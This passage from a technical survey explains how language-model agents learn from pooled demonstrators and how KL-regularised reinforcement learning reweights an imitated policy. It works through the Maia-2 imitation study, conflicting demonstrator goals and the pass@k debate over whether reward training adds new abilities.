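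$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the expected reward of $a$ in situation $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the records about $x$ that come from $a$. In words, the better demonstrator in a situation must tend to be the one who writes about it. When they arranged their simulated experts this way, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This required many experts who wrote mostly about what they knew.

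The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, such as one that needed a fact from each of two experts. A one-billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often words occur together. It got over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that writing the step down turns the problem back into choosing the right expert, because some expert knew each part. An agent that reasons in writing could combine its demonstrators' knowledge in the same way.

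### Imitating whoever fits the prompt

The engineers' example uses posterior weighting, with the ticket's subject as evidence about who would have written the record. This helps only because the engineers who know a subject tend to be the ones who write the records about it. In general, posterior weighting gives more weight to demonstrators who fit the prompt, regardless of how good they are, so it can remove the benefit of a vote among demonstrators.

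Suppose the prompt shows one of the three demonstrators in the table handling ticket 4 correctly. B gets that ticket wrong, so the demonstrator must be A or C. These two disagree on tickets 1–3 and 7–9, where the vote is tied, so the agent's score falls from 100% to 70% even though the demonstration was correct. If the prompt instead shows A's mistake on ticket 1, the model will identify A and copy all of A's other mistakes. Real demonstrators are less consistent, which makes the effect weaker, but a model that is better at recognising an author will still include fewer demonstrators in the vote.

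The chess model Maia-2 plays worse than it could when it imitates weak players. It predicts the move that a human player with a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions in which it blunders when told to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when told to imitate a strong one. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200, although its internal states contained nearly the same information about threats and other features of the position at every rating. After Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer to pick the best moves, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. A model's weights can therefore support much better play than that of the player it imitates. Similarly, a coding agent whose prompt is full of careless work might be capable of better work.

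One could instead weight demonstrators by quality. *REALM* (2026) does this in fine-tuning by learning how reliable each annotator is, using only labels that identify who wrote each answer. It treats each answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. Errors that many annotators share don't look like random guesses, so the method would presumably rate those annotators as reliable.

### Demonstrators who want different things

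Demonstrators can disagree without being wrong. One engineer may care about fast code and another about code that is easy to maintain. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies such demonstrators and assumes that each is **Pareto-optimal**, meaning that no policy does better than theirs on one goal without doing worse on another.

Pooling their records can harm both goals, as this example shows:

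| Action | Speed | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer's choice | 1 | 0 |
| Second engineer's choice | 0 | 1 |
| A compromise that neither chooses | 0.83 | 0.83 |

An agent trained on equal amounts of data from the two engineers will choose each one's action half the time and average 0.5 on each goal. The compromise would score a third of a point higher on both goals, but neither engineer chooses it, so the agent will never learn it from more data of the same kind. This is a mild failure for a single decision, since each user still gets something one of the engineers would have chosen. In a longer task, the agent may switch between goals partway through and achieve neither.

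Training a separate policy for each demonstrator avoids this but wastes data, because people with different goals still do many things the same way. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore train one policy per demonstrator, using that demonstrator's own records plus everybody's records from situations in which no two of them have acted differently. For demonstrator $\ell$, the resulting error bound is proportional to

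$$C_\ell\,\frac{S_{\text{same}}}{N} + \frac{S_{\text{diff}}}{N_\ell}.$$

Here $S_{\text{same}}$ and $S_{\text{diff}}$ are the numbers of situations in which the demonstrators agree and disagree, $N_\ell$ is the number of recorded actions from this demonstrator, and $N$ is the number from all demonstrators. $C_\ell$ is the largest ratio, over the shared situations, of how often this demonstrator meets a situation to how often it appears in the pooled data.

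With ten demonstrators, 1,000 recorded actions each, and disagreement in 50 of 1,000 situations, the expression is $950/10{,}000 + 50/1{,}000 = 0.145$ if $C_\ell = 1$. Training on each demonstrator separately gives 1, so pooling data from the situations where demonstrators agree makes the bound about seven times smaller. If the other demonstrators never visit some of the situations that this one does, $C_\ell$ can rise to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no method that learns a policy for each demonstrator from such records can avoid this dependence on overlap.

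In three small simulated tasks, policies trained on all the data together never approached Pareto optimality. The selective method did, and it needed less data than separate training. But it relies on several demonstrators meeting exactly the same situation, and two coding agents almost never have the same history. The version for continuous situations pools records from similar situations, but it has no guarantee. For a language model, a natural substitute is to put the demonstrator's name or goal in the prompt, so that the shared weights learn the habits demonstrators have in common and the label distinguishes the habits that differ.

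### What reward does to an imitated policy

Reinforcement learning adds information that demonstrations lack, namely which attempts succeeded. Developers often include a penalty that keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the imitated policy $\pi_0$. For a single response $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the aim is then to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

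$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting turns the aim into $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. (Fan derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.)

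Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and an action with an old probability of 0.1 has a reward of 1, while all other actions have a reward of 0. The action's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^{2} = 0.739$, while the others keep a total weight of 0.9. Its new probability is $0.739/1.639 = 0.45$.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The imitated policy is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, as though the reward were evidence about which response to give. The analogy is loose, because the developer chooses $\beta$ and thereby decides how strong the evidence is. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a very small $\beta$ gives the imitated policy restricted to its successes. That is the same target as imitating only the trajectories that pass the tests. In this sense, reinforcement learning with a penalty is still a kind of imitation, with the demonstrators reweighted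 by their results. (Over several turns, an action's reward must include what the agent can expect to earn afterwards, since training changes the agent's choices but not the environment's responses.)

An action with an old probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the strength of the penalty matters more:

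| Old probability | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9996 | almost 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000007 | 0.022 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising an action's probability from $p$ to 1 incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million action and $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is 6.9, far more than a reward of 1 could offset. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is only 0.014, so the optimal policy hardly depends on the demonstrators, except to choose between equally good actions. Long training can weaken the penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same. If developers train to the optimum, make the result the new reference policy and train to the optimum again, the effect is the same as halving $\beta$.

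With a weak penalty, the formula is also of little use for predicting what training will find. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of trying a one-in-a-million action, so training will almost certainly never reward it. Whether the agent finds such an action depends on how it explores and on how learning from one task changes its behaviour on others, and the formula includes neither. Fan also warns that practical algorithms only approximate this optimum.

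### New abilities or better selection?

Researchers usually approach this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reward training changes these rates to 90% and zero. With one attempt, the trained model does better, solving 45% of the problems on average compared with 16% for the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model does better, solving 96% on average compared with 50% for the trained model.

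In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training selects among solutions the base model can already produce, whereas imitating a stronger teacher can add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly finds that the usual reward training mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions instead of extending it.

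The formula cannot explain why the range would shrink. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem, so the optimal policy would do better than the base model however many attempts each gets. The losses must therefore come from imperfect training. For example, the model uses the same weights for different problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt on another.

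Some of the base models' successes may also be lucky. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that reward training then helps at every $k$. But luck is unlikely to explain all of these successes. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. A program that passes a full set of tests is also hard to write by luck.

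The evidence that reward training adds new abilities is stronger for agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. They gave each version 64 attempts at 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. The base model solved 77, the reward-trained model 81, and a model that imitated demonstrations on the same training problems 73. Reward training gained five questions over the base model and lost one, which could easily be chance. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that the base model can't solve a question, since with a 1% chance of success per attempt it would fail all 64 about half the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitator didn't,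 and the imitator solved only one that the reward-trained model didn't. The imitator's searches were also much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question compared with 40 for the base model.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that reward-trained agents beat their base models at every $k$ they tried on four benchmarks. Surprisingly, the trained agents' individual actions were no better. In identical situations, their actions were better on average in only 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. After the researchers inserted an error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The gain came largely from recovering after mistakes, and it shrank or reversed when the agents had few turns.

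These results suggest how an agent can gain an ability while using only familiar actions. If a task needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it finishes about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 95% raises the completion rate to 36%. Under the formula this is reweighting, but in practice it is a new ability, because the base model would be unlikely to finish the task in any realistic number of attempts. In a terminal task, the base model's log loss averaged 12.2 on the trained agent's actions and 10.3 on its own. Over 20 actions, such a difference would make the trained agent's run about $10^{17}$ times less likely under the base model than one of the base model's own, though part of the difference presumably comes from wording.

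The remaining disagreement is about how much combining the model must be able to do before reward training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks is enough to build solutions that the base model lacked. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could then solve larger puzzles and ones whose solutions had new structures. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if it had already imitated two-part examples. A model that had learned only the separate parts did not improve.

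Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the starting model. Reward training can make a solution more frequent if the model already sometimes produces it. A model that knows the parts of a solution but seldom combines them needs help combining them, and a model that lacks the parts must learn them first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, mastering the parts did not guarantee that reward training would teach the combination. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training tasks so that a model can learn to solve problems it otherwise never solves.

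Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they don't show what much longer training can do. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a reason to expect longer training to have different results. Early in training, a model mostly samples actions that already have high probability and seldom samples the ones that might be best. A short run may therefore only select among behaviours the model already has, even if a longer run would produce new ones.
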